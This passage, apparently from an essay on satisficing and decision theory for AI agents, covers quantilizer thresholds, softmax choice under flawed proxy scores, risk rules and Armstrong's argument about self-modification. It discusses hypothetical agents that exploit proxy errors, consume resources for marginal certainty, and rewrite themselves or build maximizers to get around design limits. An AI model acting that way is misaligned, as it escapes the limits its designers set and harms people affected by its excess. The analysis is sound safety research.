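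The two-degree limit in PIK's climate example is a convention of this sort. Damage increases with warming both below and above two degrees, but governments need a number they can negotiate over. Designers also choose an AI's threshold for a purpose, and they can state that purpose more explicitly.

### Choosing q

For a quantilizer, the purpose is to get better results than the base distribution without too much risk. If the average hidden cost of an action in the base distribution is *k*, and the designer can tolerate an average hidden cost of *C*, then *k*/*q* must be no more than *C*. The smallest acceptable value is therefore

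q = *k* / *C*

Suppose one in 100,000 human actions is disastrous, and the designer can tolerate a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster. Then q can be as low as 0.01. The better the base distribution, the lower q can be. Unlike a comparative threshold, q does not push the agent towards a new option worth 1,000 if that option has zero probability in the base distribution.

The designer cannot calculate *k* from the proxy's scores, because *k* measures the harm that the proxy leaves out. There is some reason to hope that *k* is small, since people usually notice the mistakes they make often and can include them in the objective. To check, the designer could have people examine demonstrations for harm of any kind. If they examine *N* independent demonstrations and find no disasters, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of disasters is below about 3/*N*. Showing that the rate is below one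 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 demonstrations without a disaster.

That would justify q = 0.01 for a single decision. If the agent makes 100 decisions and the designer wants the same one-in-1,000 limit to cover all of them, each decision can carry a risk of at most one in 100,000. The agent would then have to use q = 1, which means copying the base distribution. Even this calculation assumes that the examiners recognize every disaster and that the agent's situations resemble those in the demonstrations, and a designer cannot be sure of either in advance.

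Some mistakes about *k* lower the guaranteed true value more than others. In the earlier example with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, that value is 100 − 50q − *k*/q, which is highest when q is the square root of *k*/50. Suppose *k* is really 0.5, but the designer may have estimated it wrongly.

| Designer's estimate of *k* | q chosen | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 49.5 |
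| 0.5 | 0.1 | 90 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 49.5 |
| 0.00005 | 0.001 | −400.05 |

Overestimating *k* by a factor of a hundred causes the same loss as underestimating it by that factor. But the worst result of overestimating *k* is that the system copies the base distribution, while the damage from underestimating it has no limit. An uncertain designer should therefore choose a larger *q* than they would if they trusted their best guess. If the actions in the base distribution all have similar scores, selecting among them gains little, and *q* should be 1.

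### Choosing an aspiration

The natural way to choose an aspiration is to ask how much of something people need. A household that needs six apples for a pie can ask for five to seven without knowing how many the robot could get. The target then doesn't change as the robot becomes more capable.

A target based on what the agent can achieve, like the fixed fraction in the first SatisfIA learning experiments, rises as the agent becomes more capable. A target halfway up the achievable range is 55 if the range is 10 to 100, but 505 if the range is 10 to 1,000. Simon's adjustable aspiration levels would also rise as an agent became better at finding satisfactory options. Designers who want to avoid this should fix the target themselves and revise it when people's needs change.

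A fixed target can still become unsuitable. If the shop has run out of apples, the only plans that get the robot six may be extreme. Designers can check records to see how often people have reached the target by ordinary means. If shoppers have managed it on 99 days out of 100, the robot will rarely need to do anything unusual, as long as conditions stay similar. But the records cannot show whether the robot will choose an ordinary method when others are available.

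Satisficers would have to agree on what the line is for before they could settle the moral question. If it marks blame, they need a theory of how much concern for others is adequate. If it is a public standard, they need evidence about how people respond to different standards. AI designers need an independent check on the harm in the base distribution, the number of decisions the agent will make, and records of what ordinary methods achieve. They also need to decide how much harm is tolerable. Testing cannot determine this, because it depends on what the benefits are worth to the people who bear the risk.

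## Can a ranking of acts guide choice by itself?

Scalar consequentialists don't have to decide where "good enough" begins, because they only rank acts. But people turn to a moral theory to decide what to do, and critics doubt that a ranking is enough for that. AI designers face a stricter version of the problem, since a program can't act on a ranking until someone has written a rule for choosing from it.

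### Guidance without "ought"

Norcross (2006) sets out the objection in three premises: (1) a moral theory that doesn't guide action is no good; (2) a theory that doesn't tell us what we ought to do doesn't guide action; and (3) scalar utilitarianism doesn't tell us what we ought to do. He accepts the third premise, and he accepts the first as long as "guiding action" means giving people reasons to act, but he rejects the second.

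In his defence, Norcross argues that judging an act to be worse than another can motivate people just as judging it to be wrong can. Some philosophers think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel some motivation to avoid it. If so, Norcross argues, judging an act to be worse than another should motivate people in the same way. Other philosophers think that judgements of wrongness move only people who already care about avoiding wrongdoing. In that case, people who care about doing good will be moved by judging an act to be worse. Few of us care about doing the best we can, but many of us don't care about doing what we ought to do either. Norcross compares this to choosing what to eat, where the belief that cauliflower is better for you than pizza has more influence on your choice if you think it is much better.

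Lawlor agrees that a ranking guides people to some extent, but he thinks the guidance is seriously weaker without "ought". He considers cases in which the agent has no competing reasons, such as self-interest. Suppose you can press one of two equally accessible buttons, one of which saves five lives and the other one life. Lawlor argues that Norcross can't plausibly deny that in such a case you ought to do what you have most moral reason to do. Norcross does deny that this "ought" follows from having most moral reason. His position is easier to accept when a person's own interests are also at stake, because he leaves people to weigh those against morality for themselves, but the button case involves no such interests.

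In *Consequentialism and Permissibility* (2010), McElwee replied to Lawlor that the strongest version of the scalar view does guide action. In his later article, McElwee points out that one of the main senses of "ought" is having most reason to do something, and a scalar consequentialist can say which act that is. A ranking also helps people who won't do what is best, so useful guidance doesn't require a line between right and wrong. A consumer magazine that named only the best car would be little use to readers who couldn't afford it. Similarly, a donor unwilling to give $30,000 can still learn that $15,000 is much better than $3,000.

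### The force of "must"

McElwee objects instead that a ranking can support recommending an act but can't establish that anyone must do it. He explains the force of "must" through the emotions. People who break an obligation normally deserve blame, and they have reason to feel guilty. If you thought about walking away from a child drowning in a pond, you would feel a barrier against it and think that feeling appropriate, besides noticing that saving the child ranks higher.

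Lawlor thinks consequentialists don't care about permissibility at all, and he gives scalar consequentialists credit only for admitting it. McElwee thinks consequentialists can consistently care about permissibility if they connect it with blame.

Besides the case of the blameless Agnes, Norcross has another argument against defining wrong acts as those worth punishing. Suppose two people do the same thing with the same intention and the same results. If punishment would do good in only one case, the definition implies that only that person acted wrongly. A defender might say that wrongness creates a presumption in favour of blame, which other considerations can outweigh, and that innocence creates a presumption against it. Norcross replies that utilitarians recognize no such presumptions. They have to judge it better to punish Agnes if that would do even slightly more good than leaving her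 alone, whereas a real presumption of innocence would outweigh such a small gain.

McElwee bases his reply about Agnes on the difference between acts and feelings of blame. Reproaching a mafia boss might get you killed, so you may have most reason to keep quiet, but his brutality still warrants your anger. A consequentialist can judge the reproach by its results without judging the anger that way. Norcross already makes a similar exception, because he doesn't think we should assess reasons for belief by their consequences.

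A theory of warranted blame needs information that a ranking of outcomes doesn't contain. In *Degrees and demands*, Elinor Mason uses the familiar example of two equally careless drivers, only one of whom kills a pedestrian, to show that the same state of mind can have very different results. If blame depends even partly on a person's state of mind, choosing a point on the ranking isn't enough to determine where blame begins.

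### Demands in degrees

In a 2025 *Utilitas* article on Norcross's 2020 book, Mason accepts that morality has no sharp cut-offs but holds that it does make demands. She compares morality as Norcross sees it to a doctor who describes the benefits and risks of each treatment but always refuses to say which to choose. This is appropriate with an adult patient, who has authority over her own life. But suppose the patient is an unconscious child who will almost certainly die without an operation and almost certainly live with one. The doctor would overrule parents who refused, and Mason thinks the law rightly permits this because morality demands that the doctor save the child.

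Demands can still vary in strength. When Mason tells her children they must do their homework, she means it, but with much less force than when she tells them not to accept friend requests from strangers. Blame can vary too. Helping a struggling old person most of the way across a road does slightly less good than helping them all the way, but it would be absurd to call it wrong. As the help gets worse, the helper deserves less praise and eventually some blame, with a grey area in between. Mason argues that if moral reasons never made demands, nobody would deserve blame for ignoring them, just as nobody deserves blame for choosing cornflakes over a gourmet meal.

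Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replies that the reasons to save the child are immensely stronger than the reasons to let the parents refuse, and that such a large difference can feel like a command. He also thinks that calling one choice vastly worse than another already criticizes it.

Norcross suggests how scalar consequentialists could include blame in their theory. They could identify the character traits most opposed to their aims, such as callous indifference to suffering, and call those traits blameworthy. They could then extend the term to acts that typically result from such traits, and defend calling those acts wrong by showing that the practice has good results. Norcross distrusts our intuitions about who deserves blame because religions, rulers and corporations have influenced them too much, so he doesn't want to make blame more fundamental than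 this.

As Norcross says, he and Mason may partly disagree about the meaning of "demand". But his proposal reintroduces a line whose position depends on what is useful, as with a speed limit. McElwee could still object that the mafia boss deserves our anger whether or not a practice of blaming people like him is useful.

### A rival theory or common ground?

Kagan (2025) complains in *Is Norcross Right about Right?* that Norcross uses "scalar consequentialism" inconsistently. In most places, Norcross seems to reject all claims about rightness. Elsewhere, he denies only that rightness is fundamental, and adds a contextualist account in which the conversational context determines how good an act must be to count as "right". Kagan points out that maximizers and satisficers could also accept scalar consequentialism in this second sense and add their own accounts of rightness. All three would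 then accept the same ranking, so it would not be a rival theory.

Norcross replies that he is explaining how people use a word, and that no single property of rightness exists for the three theories to disagree about. The word "here" likewise refers to different places depending on the speaker, but no place has a property of hereness. Suppose two admirers of Ayn Rand keep discussing her novel while some children drown nearby. If one tells the other that this is permissible, the sentence may be true by the standards of their conversation. But saving the children would have been much better, and that is true in any conversation.

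Kagan also thinks it is useful to know that an act is required. The requirement may not be a further reason to do the act, but you learn from it that the reasons in favour are decisive, so doing anything else would be a mistake. Norcross asks what makes reasons decisive, and suspects the answer will just be the maximizing rule again.

He also gives an example to show that people needn't care whether even their own acts are right. A utilitarian wakes up with a hangover and remembers making two decisions the day before. In one, a friend persuaded him to choose the better of the two options he was considering, but he can't remember which. In the first decision, the better option would have added 10 units of happiness and was the best thing he could do. In the second, it would have added 11 units, but a third option he had already ruled out was better still. He should hope that his friend persuaded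 him in the second decision, even though he would then have acted wrongly both times.

Like the case of Smith and Jones, this is a good argument that crossing the line adds no value. But the utilitarian with the hangover is looking back at choices he has already made, while Kagan is concerned with people who still have to choose. At some point they have to stop comparing options and act on one.

### Three ways to turn scores into an act

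People who accept a ranking of acts can leave the final choice to their own psychology. Stronger reasons usually influence them more, but affection, tiredness and self-interest also affect what they choose. A program needs an explicit rule for picking an act based on the scores.

Suppose a program has three plans, with scores of 10, 9 and 2. The simplest rule is to take the plan with the top score. A second rule, softmax, chooses each plan with a probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. A higher T makes differences in score matter less. Heitzig's group used a rule of this kind to choose among plans that hit a target. A third rule sets a threshold, here 8, and chooses at random among the plans that score above it.

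| Plan's score | Take the top score | Softmax, T = 1 | Softmax, T = 5 | Random choice above 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 73.1% | 49.5% | 50% |
| 9 | 0% | 26.9% | 40.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 0.02% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Average score | 10 | 9.73 | 8.80 | 9.5 |

The first rule is maximizing. Its designer might call the second plan "slightly worse" instead of "wrong", but the program would behave the same way.

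Softmax seems closer to the spirit of the scalar view, because it responds to how much better one plan is than another. With T = 5, the program is about 1.2 times as likely to choose the plan that scores 10 as the one that scores 9, and five times as likely to choose it as the one that scores 2. But these ratios grow exponentially with the difference in score. Suppose a flaw in the proxy objective gives a fourth plan a score of 100. The program is then about 66 million times as likely to choose this plan as the one that scores 10, and it chooses something else only about three times in 100 million.

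Raising T to 50 reduces the probability that the program chooses the flawed plan to 68%. But with only the original three plans, the program now picks the worst one 30% of the time. And if the flawed plan scored 1,000, the program would again almost certainly choose it.

Softmax also depends on things unrelated to how good the plans are. If the program's list includes a million minor variations on the plan that scores 2, then with T = 5 the program picks one of them 99.999% of the time. If the designer changes the units by multiplying the three original scores by ten and leaves T at 5, the probability of the top plan rises from 49.5% to 88%. The designer therefore has to choose T and decide what counts as a separate plan, and the ranking doesn't settle either question.

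The third rule handles the flawed plan better. Three plans are now above the line, so the program picks each with a probability of one-third, whether the flawed plan scores 100 or 1,000. But the designer has brought back a threshold, and the program treats scores of 9 and 1,000 alike, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that there are much stronger reasons to choose a much better act. A quantilizer also uses a threshold, but its guarantee comes from the base distribution, not the ranking.

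### What a defender could add

Choosing a selection rule is an act, so scalar consequentialists can rank the rules by their results. If the scores are accurate, the last row of the table gives that ranking, and the rule of taking the top score ranks first. A scalar consequentialist would say that there is more moral reason to use this rule than any other, but not that the designer has to use it.

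Lawlor's point about competing reasons applies here too. A donor who stops at $15,000 can weigh their own savings against the lives they could save, but a program guided only by the ranking has no competing reason to set against the top plan. Scalar consequentialism alone therefore does not moderate what the program does.

A defender could add that the scores may be wrong. Suppose the plan that scores 10 has a probability *p* of really being worth −100, while the other scores are reliable. Its expected value is then

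10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*

which is less than 9 if *p* is greater than 1/110, or about 0.9%. A designer who knew *p* could correct the scores and still tell the program to take the top one. Choosing at random between the two plans would give a result halfway between them, so it could never beat the better plan on average. Randomizing is easier to defend when the designer can't tell which scores to distrust, but the defender then needs some assumption about likely errors, and that can't come from the ranking.

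The program could instead behave like Mason's doctor. It could describe the plans and how much better each is than the next, and leave the choice to a person, who can take other reasons into account. A person who thought the top plan too extreme could see how much they would lose by choosing the second. But a program with thousands of plans can show only a few of them, so it needs a rule for choosing which. If it showed the ten highest-scoring plans, the flawed one would be at the top of the list, and the person would have to notice the flaw.

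## What must be good enough when outcomes are uncertain?

In most of the cases used against satisficing, the agent knows what each option will lead to. Mary knows how many people will survive under each option, and Tucker considers only situations where the agent knows how the options rank. Real agents seldom know this much, so a satisficer has to say whether the average result, the chance of a good result, or something else must be good enough.

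The choice can change whether the donor has given enough. A gift of $15,000 saves five lives on average, which is above the threshold of three. The actual number varies because the gift protects about 2,500 children, each with roughly a 1 in 500 chance of being saved by the drugs. If those chances are independent, the gift saves at least three lives about 87.5% of the time. A satisficer who requires three lives saved on average would approve of the gift, but one who requires a 90% chance of saving at least three would want the donor to give about $16,000.

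### Four rules and four options

Let X be the value that an option turns out to have, and let *t* be the threshold. There are at least four ways to use *t*:

1. Accept an option if its expected value, E[X], is at least *t*.
2. Accept an option if the probability that X reaches *t* is at least *p*.
3. Choose the option with the greatest probability of reaching *t*.
4. Choose the option with the greatest expected value when gains above *t* do not count, which means the highest E[min(X, *t*)].

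The first two are satisficing rules, since several options can pass. The third and fourth are maximizing rules with a threshold built in. The table applies them with *t* = 100 and *p* = 0.9.

| Option | Expected value | Chance of at least 100 | Expected value with gains above 100 ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 for certain | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| B: an even chance of 220 or 0 | 110 | 50% | 50 |
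| C: 99 for certain | 99 | 0% | 99 |
| D: a 95% chance of 100 and a 5% chance of −10,000 | −405 | 95% | −405 |

All four rules accept A. The expected-value rule also accepts B, because the possible 220 makes up for the possible 0. Similarly, an agent can meet a target for average temperature by mixing extremes. The probability rule rejects B but accepts D, whose expected value is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 10,000 = −405. Because it counts 99 and −10,000 equally as failures, it also rejects C, which is certain to fall short by one unit.

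If A is unavailable, the expected-value rule accepts only B, both probability rules pick D, and the capped rule picks C. Saying only that the result should be "at least 100" doesn't specify which rule to use.

### The pink car and the last fraction of a percent

The third and fourth rules may look moderate, because an agent that follows them gains nothing from an outcome better than *t*. Yudkowsky's example of the pink car shows why this is not enough. Suppose an AI's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing, so the AI has no reason to paint one for its own sake. But its expected utility is

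1 × P(at least one pink car) + 0 × P(no pink car) = P(at least one pink car)

and it can always try to raise that probability. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success scores higher than a plan with a 0.999 chance, however much more the first one costs. If for every plan there is a slightly better one that takes slightly more energy, the AI will use all the energy it can get. It might even paint a great many cars, in case it was wrong about the first.

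Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, makes the same point with the broomstick from Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. Mickey Mouse wants the broomstick to fill a cauldron by one o'clock. The goal covers only one cauldron and a fixed period, and the broomstick receives the maximum score once the cauldron is 90% full. But its cameras might be faulty, or its memory corrupted, so it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. Another bucket of water always makes success a little more likely, so the broomstick keeps adding water and floods the workshop.

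Capping value therefore does not limit effort. An agent will stop only if its objective also penalizes effort or its decision rule lets it stop. Suppose the AI is 90% sure that it has painted the car, and each further check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. Three checks would raise its confidence to 99%, 99.9% and 99.99%, for gains of 0.09, 0.009 and 0.0009. If checking carries no penalty, the AI never stops. If each check carries a penalty of 0.001 on the same scale, the third is not worthwhile, so the AI stops at 99.9%. The designer then has to get the penalties right, because an AI penalized only for the electricity it uses would still see no downside to using up other people's property.

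Arbital's solution is to accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. This allows the broomstick to stop but doesn't require it to, as with the similar rule for the pink car. When every outcome is worth either 0 or 1, expected utility equals the probability of success, so Arbital's rule is an example of both the first rule and the second.

### Safety first

Economists have long used rules like the third for investors who want above all to avoid disaster. A. D. Roy proposed the "safety-first" principle in 1952. His investor minimizes the probability of disaster, but only among portfolios whose expected final wealth is at least the disaster level, as Chiu, Wong and Li (2012) explain in *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*. They find that without the condition on expected wealth, the problem can become one of reaching a target,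 and the investor makes large bets with borrowed money.

For example, an investor has 90, needs 100, and can make only fair bets, which neither gain nor lose money on average. If the investor stakes L to win 10, the probability of success is L/(L + 10).

| Amount staked to win 10 | Chance of reaching 100 | Wealth after losing | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 0 | 90 |
| 990 | 99% | −900 | 90 |
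| 9,990 | 99.9% | −9,900 | 90 |

An investor who only wants the best chance of reaching 100 will borrow as much as possible. Larger bets make failure less likely but more ruinous, as in option D. If the disaster level is 100, Roy's condition rules out D, and it rules out all these bets because their expected wealth is only 90.

Roy's threshold, though, is the level below which an outcome is a disaster, while a satisficer's is the level at which an outcome is good enough. If A is unavailable and an investor treats anything below 100 as a disaster, Roy's condition rules out C as well as D and leaves only the coin flip, B. If the disaster level is 0, the investor rejects D but has no way to choose between A, B and C, since none of them can fall below 0. Jansen and colleagues (2000), in *Portfolio Selection with Limited Downside Risk*, describe a similar defect. If the minimum return is below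 what a riskless asset pays, the problem becomes trivial, since holding that asset makes failure impossible.

Investors also rarely know the exact probability of disaster. Safety-first theorists handled this with Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely results vary). If μ is above the disaster level *d*, then

P(X ≤ *d*) ≤ σ² / (μ − *d*)²

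With *d* = 100, a portfolio with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 5 has at most a 25% chance of disaster. One with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 8 has at most a 16% chance, so the more variable portfolio has the better guarantee. These limits are loose because they assume so little about how the returns are distributed. If the returns followed a bell curve, the chances would be about 2.3% and 0.6%.

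Later economists took account of how far a result falls short. Sarma and colleagues, in *Comparing Downside Risk Measures for Heavy Tailed Distributions*, trace this approach to work by Bawa and Fishburn in the 1970s, who measured risk by weighting the deviations below a target by their probabilities. The fourth rule belongs to this family, because

E[min(X, *t*)] = *t* − (average shortfall below *t*)

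The average shortfalls of A, B, C and D are 0, 50, 1 and 505, so ranking them from smallest to largest gives the same order as the capped expected value. A more cautious version squares each shortfall before averaging. A guaranteed shortfall of 10 is worse than a 5% chance of a shortfall of 100 by the plain average (10 against 5), but better by the average of the squares (100 against 500).

### When the target itself is uncertain

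The threshold itself may be uncertain. For example, a company trying to satisfy its customers may not know exactly what they will accept. In *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) treat the threshold as a random quantity T and have the agent choose the option most likely to meet it. They prove that nobody could tell from the agent's choices whether it was doing this or maximizing expected utility.

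The proof is short in outline. Rescale the agent's utility function U so that it runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Since it rises with the outcome, it has the same shape as a table of cumulative probabilities, and we can read U(*x*) as the probability that *x* meets the target. If the target is independent of the option's result, then

E[U(X)] = P(X ≥ T)

The choice of target then determines which rule the agent follows. The table gives each option's chance of meeting each of three targets. "Anywhere" means that every value in the range is equally likely.

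| Option | Exactly 100 | Anywhere from −10,000 to 100 | Anywhere from −10,000 to 220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 98.83% |
| B | 50% | 99.50% | 98.92% |
| C | 0% | 99.99% | 98.82% |
| D | 95% | 95% | 93.88% |

The first column matches the third rule. The second ranks the options A, C, B, D, as the capped rule does. The third puts B first, as maximizing expected value does. An agent that describes its goal as meeting a target may therefore be an ordinary maximizer. Bordley and LiCalzi intended this, since they wanted to talk about targets while keeping "the optimizing principle as a guide to rational decisions."

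The equivalence could also explain why an agent is cautious. In *Expected Utility Without Utility*, which presents an earlier version of the result, Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996) suggest that the agent may want to avoid ruin without knowing exactly where ruin begins. A utility function that flattens out as outcomes improve corresponds to a target that is probably low, so the agent cares most about avoiding the worst outcomes. Castagnoli and Li Calzi admit that none of their interpretations of the target is completely convincing.

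Targets can also move, as Simon's aspiration levels do. Bordley and LiCalzi consider an agent who adjusts the target towards whatever result it is evaluating. If the target starts at 100 and the agent moves it halfway to the result, a result of 120 raises the target to 110 and still meets it, while a result of 80 lowers it to 90 and still misses. This adjustment changes how large a success or failure seems, but not which results count as successes. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* finds that utilities cannot always be translated into targets when there are several quantities at once.

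### Quantile maximization

Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, studies an agent who judges each option by one quantile of its possible results. The τ-quantile of an option is the smallest value *z* such that the result is *z* or lower with probability at least τ. The 0.5-quantile is the median. Rostek's agent picks a τ and takes the option with the highest τ-quantile. At τ = 0 the agent compares only the worst possible results, and at τ = 1 only the best.

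| Option | τ = 0.03 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 220 |
| C | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| D | −10,000 | 100 | 100 |

Quantile maximization differs from quantilization, despite the similar name, because a quantile maximizer takes the best option by its own measure instead of choosing at random.

Quantiles treat C more sensibly than the probability rule does, since 99 is almost as good as 100. They also require only a ranking of outcomes, so an agent can use them for exam grades or customer ratings, where nobody can say how much better one level is than the next. They are also robust, because a one-in-a-hundred chance of an absurdly high score, perhaps caused by an error, does not affect the 0.1-quantile.

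Option D shows the drawback of this robustness. At τ = 0.1 it ties with A, and it would still tie if the possible loss were ten million instead of ten thousand. A designer could lower τ to 0.03, but the agent would then ignore any disaster with a probability below 3%. Rostek advises against using the rule when the spread of outcomes matters.

Engineers face the same choice when they train an AI to earn reward while keeping some cost, such as collisions, within a limit. Li, Ruan and Geng (2025), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that most earlier methods limit the average cost. A robot with a cost of 0 in 95 of 100 runs and 150 in the other five averages 7.5, so it meets a limit of 10. Li and colleagues instead limit the probability that the cost exceeds the threshold, which is equivalent to capping a quantile of the cost. They tested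 this on three simulated tasks in which a robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and report that their method met the safety limits and earned more reward than rival methods. But limiting how often the cost exceeds 10 does not limit how far it exceeds 10.

### Repeated choices

An act with a 95% chance of being good enough sounds fairly safe. If an agent performs 20 such acts and their results are independent, the chance that all of them are good enough is

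0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

For a 90% chance that all 20 acts are good enough, each act needs a 99.5% chance. With 1,000 acts, each needs about 99.99%. A designer who demands a high probability of complete success over a long period therefore pushes the agent towards near-certainty in every act, which is the same pressure that makes the broomstick fetch more water.

Repeating an act can also make success more likely, if good results can compensate for bad ones. The next table shows the chance that repeating B or D yields an average of at least 100 per act.

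| Number of acts | B | D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 20 | 59% | 36% |
| 100 | 82% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | Almost zero |

With *p* = 0.9, the probability rule accepts each D separately but rejects 20 of them as a package. It rejects each B separately but accepts 1,000 of them as a package. The rule's verdict therefore depends on what counts as one choice. The expected-value rule avoids this problem because it accepts B and rejects D however many times the agent repeats them.

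In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering a colleague a bet on a coin toss, to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused a single toss because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but he was willing to take 100 tosses. He would come out ahead if he won at least 34 of them, which has a probability of over 99%.

Samuelson proves that someone who maximizes expected utility cannot reason like this. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth he could reach during the series. Before the last toss, he would want to refuse it, whatever had happened so far. The same is then true of the toss before it, and so on back to the first. The colleague looked at the probability of a gain and neglected how much he could lose, which had grown from $100 to $10,000. Ross (1999) describes a reply from Benartzi and Thaler, who agree that the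 colleague was irrational but think his mistake was refusing the single toss. They find it implausible that anyone would turn down 100 tosses with an expected gain of $5,000 and hardly any chance of a loss. If expected utility theory implies that someone should turn them down, they count that against the theory.

Samuelson also warns against choosing whichever of two options will probably leave you better off, because this rule can rank options in a circle. Let X be a 51% chance of a small gain and a 49% chance of a large loss, let Y be nothing, and let Z be a 51% chance of a small loss and a 49% chance of a large gain. X probably beats Y, and Y probably beats Z, but Z beats X about 74% of the time. A fixed target avoids the circle because each option has a single probability of meeting it. If the target is to lose nothing, the probabilities are 51% for X, 100% for Y and 49% for Z.

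Rules based on probabilities and quantiles can also make an agent reconsider its plans midway. Suppose a machine has an 8% chance of breaking down, and otherwise the result will be 100. For an agent that maximizes the 0.1-quantile, the choice of repair after a breakdown makes no difference at the outset, because the quantile is 100 regardless. Its plan might therefore include a reckless repair. Once the machine has broken, the agent applies the same rule again and prefers a careful repair. Gilbert and Weng (2016) list three responses in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*: choose afresh at every step, stick to the original plan, or look for a compromise. They have their agent stick to the plan, which makes it predictable but could commit it to the reckless repair.

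All these calculations assume that results are independent. If 20 copies of an AI share a flaw that makes them all fail together 5% of the time, the chance that all 20 succeed is still 95%. But repetition then offers no protection, because when the copies fail there are no successes to offset the failures.

### Which rule for which purpose

For the donor, expected value is the best answer. The third life saved matters as much as the second or the fourth, so saving exactly three has no special importance. Other donors' gifts also save lives, and across many gifts the total saved is likely to be close to the expected total. The same reasoning supports B for an agent that makes many small, independent choices and can survive a run of bad luck.

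A minimum probability makes more sense when outcomes change sharply at the threshold. If a slight overload and a larger one would both bring down a bridge, the engineer gains little by distinguishing them. Jansen and colleagues suggest that it may be better to treat all returns below a survival threshold as equally risky. Where some failures are much worse than others, as in D, the rule needs a separate limit on the worst ones. The rule also needs to cover a fixed period, so that the agent cannot take the full permitted risk again with every act.

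Maximizing the probability of success is a good rule for choosing once from a short list of options when only success matters. For example, a patient choosing between two equally burdensome treatments for a fatal disease should take the one with the better chance of survival. The rule works badly for an autonomous agent, which can keep inventing more extreme ways to become slightly more certain of success.

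The capped rule is best when a surplus is useless but the size of a shortage matters, as with a town's water supply. Because it is still a maximizing rule, an AI that follows it has the same trouble with the pink car. A designer could turn it into a satisficing rule by accepting any option whose capped expected value is at least 95. This rule accepts A and C and rejects B and D. If success counts as 100 and failure as 0, it also lets an agent stop once it is 95% sure of painting the car. But it works only if the objective scores bad outcomes correctly. If the objective scored the loss of 10,000 as 0, D would score exactly 95 and pass.

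## Does a moderate agent stay moderate?

In the examples so far, the agent's way of choosing stayed fixed. An agent that can rewrite its own code, or build another AI to do the work, can replace that way of choosing. In a 2011 LessWrong post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer with this ability would tend to turn itself into a maximizer.

### Armstrong's argument

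Armstrong's satisficer accepts a plan if its expected value reaches a target. With a target of nine paperclips, a 90% chance of having made ten is enough, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. He then compares a maximizer with an otherwise identical satisficer that values the same thing, U:

E[U] with the maximizer in charge ≥ E[U] with the satisficer in charge

This holds because the maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected U, while the satisficer sometimes makes a different one. So if the satisficer could reach its target with some complicated strategy, it could also reach it by becoming a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry out the strategy. For an agent that already improves itself, becoming a maximizer may be easier than carrying out the strategy directly. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers can very reliably ban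 them from becoming maximizers.

He mentions one exception, where other agents punish maximizers. An agent that ignores gains above a cap could also lose by handing control to a maximizer that counts those gains. But Armstrong told a reader who raised a similar point that the capped agent is already a maximizer.

Designers could prevent the agent from editing its own code, but it might still build a separate maximizer. Readers of the post thought this was the more likely danger. The maximizer might keep making paperclips after the satisficer had its nine and stopped.

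### Permitting the step and favouring it

The word "want" in Armstrong's title is stronger than his inequality supports. The inequality shows that if the agent would reach its target by staying a satisficer, it would also reach it by becoming a maximizer. The agent may therefore do either, and the inequality gives it no reason to prefer becoming a maximizer.

Yudkowsky describes the problem in terms of reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable if it would not choose to replace its decision rule with another. A maximizer is usually stable because, by its own measure, any other rule would do no better and might do worse. A satisficer finds its own rule acceptable and would be willing to build another satisficer, but it would be equally willing to build a maximizer.

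What a satisficer does therefore depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. Suppose the target is 95 and it has found three.

| Plan | Expected score | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task itself | 96 | 10 |
| Build a satisficer to do it | 95 | 6 |
| Build a maximizer to do it | 99.9 | 5 |

All three plans are acceptable. If the agent picks one at random, it builds the maximizer one time in three. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, the result depends on its search order. If it takes the plan with the least effort, it builds the maximizer every time. The effort figures are invented, but Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect something like them. At many points in a program, he argues, code that takes the highest-ranked solution is as easy to write as code that takes a random good one. He adds that people who want to save effort also build machines to do things for them.

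Sometimes the satisficer has a positive reason to convert. A reader called BruceyB imagined Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because nine is enough. Her expected total is

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

which misses her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten, and her expected total would be exactly 9. Only by rewriting herself can she reach the target.

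Sally could avoid this by choosing a complete strategy at the start and keeping to it. She would then behave like a maximizer on this show without becoming one. Her difficulty also comes from her ambitious target, since 9 is the most anyone could expect to win. With a target of 8.5, she would not need to become a maximizer. The pressure to become one is therefore greatest when the threshold is close to the best the agent can do.

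Requiring the agent to remain satisfied doesn't fix the problem. Armstrong considered a rule that the expected value must never fall below the target. An agent that had reached the target could obey this rule by blinding itself, since it would then never receive evidence that would lower the expected value.

### Quantilizers and target ranges

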